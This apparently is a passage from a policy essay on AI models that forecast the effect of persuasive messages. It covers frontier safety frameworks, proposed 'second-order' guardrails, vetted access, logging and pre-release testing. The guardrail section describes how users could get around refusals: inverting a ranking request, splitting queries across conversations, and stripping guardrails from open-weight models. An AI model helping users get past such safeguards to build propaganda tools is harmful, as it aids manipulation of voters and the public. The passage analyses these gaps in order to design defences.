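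The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation by the company's own models. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. However, the definition refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model". A forecaster that interacts only with campaign staff changes voters' minds indirectly, through the messages the staff send. On a plain reading, it would not reach the threshold, however well it ranked those messages.

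The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, saying that the framework now covered only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political use and its investigations of misuse.

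OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 may cover a predictor better than the old category did, because they forbid using its services for political campaigning, whether the campaign asks for a speech or a ranking. But to enforce them, OpenAI has to recognise that a request comes from a campaign, and a request for a ranking can look like ordinary market research. Removing the category also means the framework no longer requires a test of persuasive skill before release.

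### Restricting harmful simulations

Most safeguards on language models are meant to stop them from writing harmful text. After GPT-4 ranked anti-vaccine posts that it would have refused to write, Hewitt and colleagues proposed "second-order" guardrails, which would also stop a model from simulating experiments with harmful aims. These guardrails would have exceptions for research and content moderation. For example, a model would refuse to tell an ordinary user which of twenty posts would most discourage vaccination, but it would still answer a platform's moderators.

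Refusing requests based on their stated aim would block the most obvious misuse, but users could easily avoid it. A user who wants to discourage vaccination could ask which posts would most encourage it, then choose the ones at the bottom of the list. Users could also ask about each post in a separate conversation, as if they were running a survey, and compare the answers themselves. A guardrail would therefore have to evaluate the posts and the survey question together, across conversations, whatever reason the user gives.

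The exceptions also require the company to verify who is asking, because a moderator and a propagandist would submit the same posts and question.

Political messages are harder to write rules for than vaccine posts. Few people would object to a refusal to help lower vaccination rates, but only some people would consider a message that raises support for lower taxes harmful. Second-order guardrails could reasonably cover lies about when to vote. If they covered all persuasive political messages, they would also stop charities and small campaigns from checking whether their leaflets work.

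Guardrails could hinder researchers considerably. The *Nature* version of the study tested GPT-4 for running pilot studies, choosing which interventions to try and finding published effects that need replication. Research on misinformation would trigger refusals most often, because it uses the same harmful messages that the guardrails are meant to catch.

### Other ways to limit access

An operator that builds a single-purpose forecaster has more options than a company with a general chatbot, because it can decide what the product does.

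| Measure | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users | Limit set by open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order guardrails | Openly harmful rankings | Mistaken refusals, especially in misinformation research | Users can remove the guardrails |
| Releasing only aggregate trends | Direct scoring of messages | No pilot studies or message tests | Users can score messages with another model |
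| Vetted access | Anonymous misuse | Delay and paperwork | Rejected applicants can use another model |
| Logging message rankings | Little at first, but it helps investigators | Loss of confidentiality | No operator sees queries that people run themselves |
| Testing before release | Unknowing release of a strong persuasion tool | Delay and the cost of human experiments | Users can train the model further after the test |

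The simplest restriction is to release only aggregate trends. Users can't test a message on a fixed table of national forecasts, and rounding the figures to the nearest 5 points would hide most effects of 1 or 2 points. The operator must not also answer what-if questions, because users could work out a campaign's effect from the answers. Gong and colleagues' method suits this restriction because it estimates a whole group's answers without creating a persona that a user could show an advertisement to. The operator would still have to prevent users from adding a message to the request.

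Vetted access keeps effect forecasts available to people such as health officials, but the operator must decide whether political parties qualify. Accepting all of them gives every campaign a better tool for persuasion, while accepting only some gives those parties an advantage over their opponents. High prices could also give some parties an advantage, and Novelli and colleagues worry that only rich parties will be able to afford the most detailed simulations. The researchers also recommend rules for use within a party, which the operator could make conditions of access. The party would document each simulation, have different teams commission and interpret it, and accept an outside audit when the stakes were high.

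Logging is less restrictive. Operators could look for customers who submit many texts with the same survey question and audience, but many legitimate experiments would show the same pattern. Researchers who use predictions to make an experiment more precise, as van Loon and Kanopka propose, might need 10,000 predictions, one for each of 2,000 participants under each of five messages. Reviewers could check such requests against the researchers' registered study plan. The log would need protection, because its draft messages and their predicted effects would be valuable to a rival campaign and could help train another persuader.

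A test before release could show whether any of these restrictions are necessary. Developers would give the forecaster messages from randomised experiments it had never seen and check how well its ranking of them matched the results. They should compare messages on the same subject, as a campaign would, and also test whether a chatbot persuades people more when its replies are chosen by the forecaster's scores.

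The test would need to include many messages. If a forecaster's predictions correlated at 0.5 with the results for 20 messages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the developers could hardly tell whether the forecaster was useless or very good. With 200 messages, it would run from about 0.39 to 0.60. Published experiments could supply that many messages, but their results may be in newer models' training data, so developers would need to pay for new experiments or get unpublished data from researchers.

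All these measures are less effective for models with publicly downloadable weights, because users can run them without going through a provider. Some of these models already predict experimental results well. Kolluri and colleagues trained open models further on data from past experiments, and users could do the same with any forecaster whose weights are released. A developer planning such a release should also test a copy trained this way, because the developer couldn't take the weights back.

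The most useful comparison in such a test is with the best open models. If a new forecaster ranks messages no better than those models do, restricting it would burden honest users and hardly slow down a determined propagandist. If it ranks them much better, keeping its weights private and controlling who can use it to score messages would deny propagandists an advantage, at least until open models catch up.
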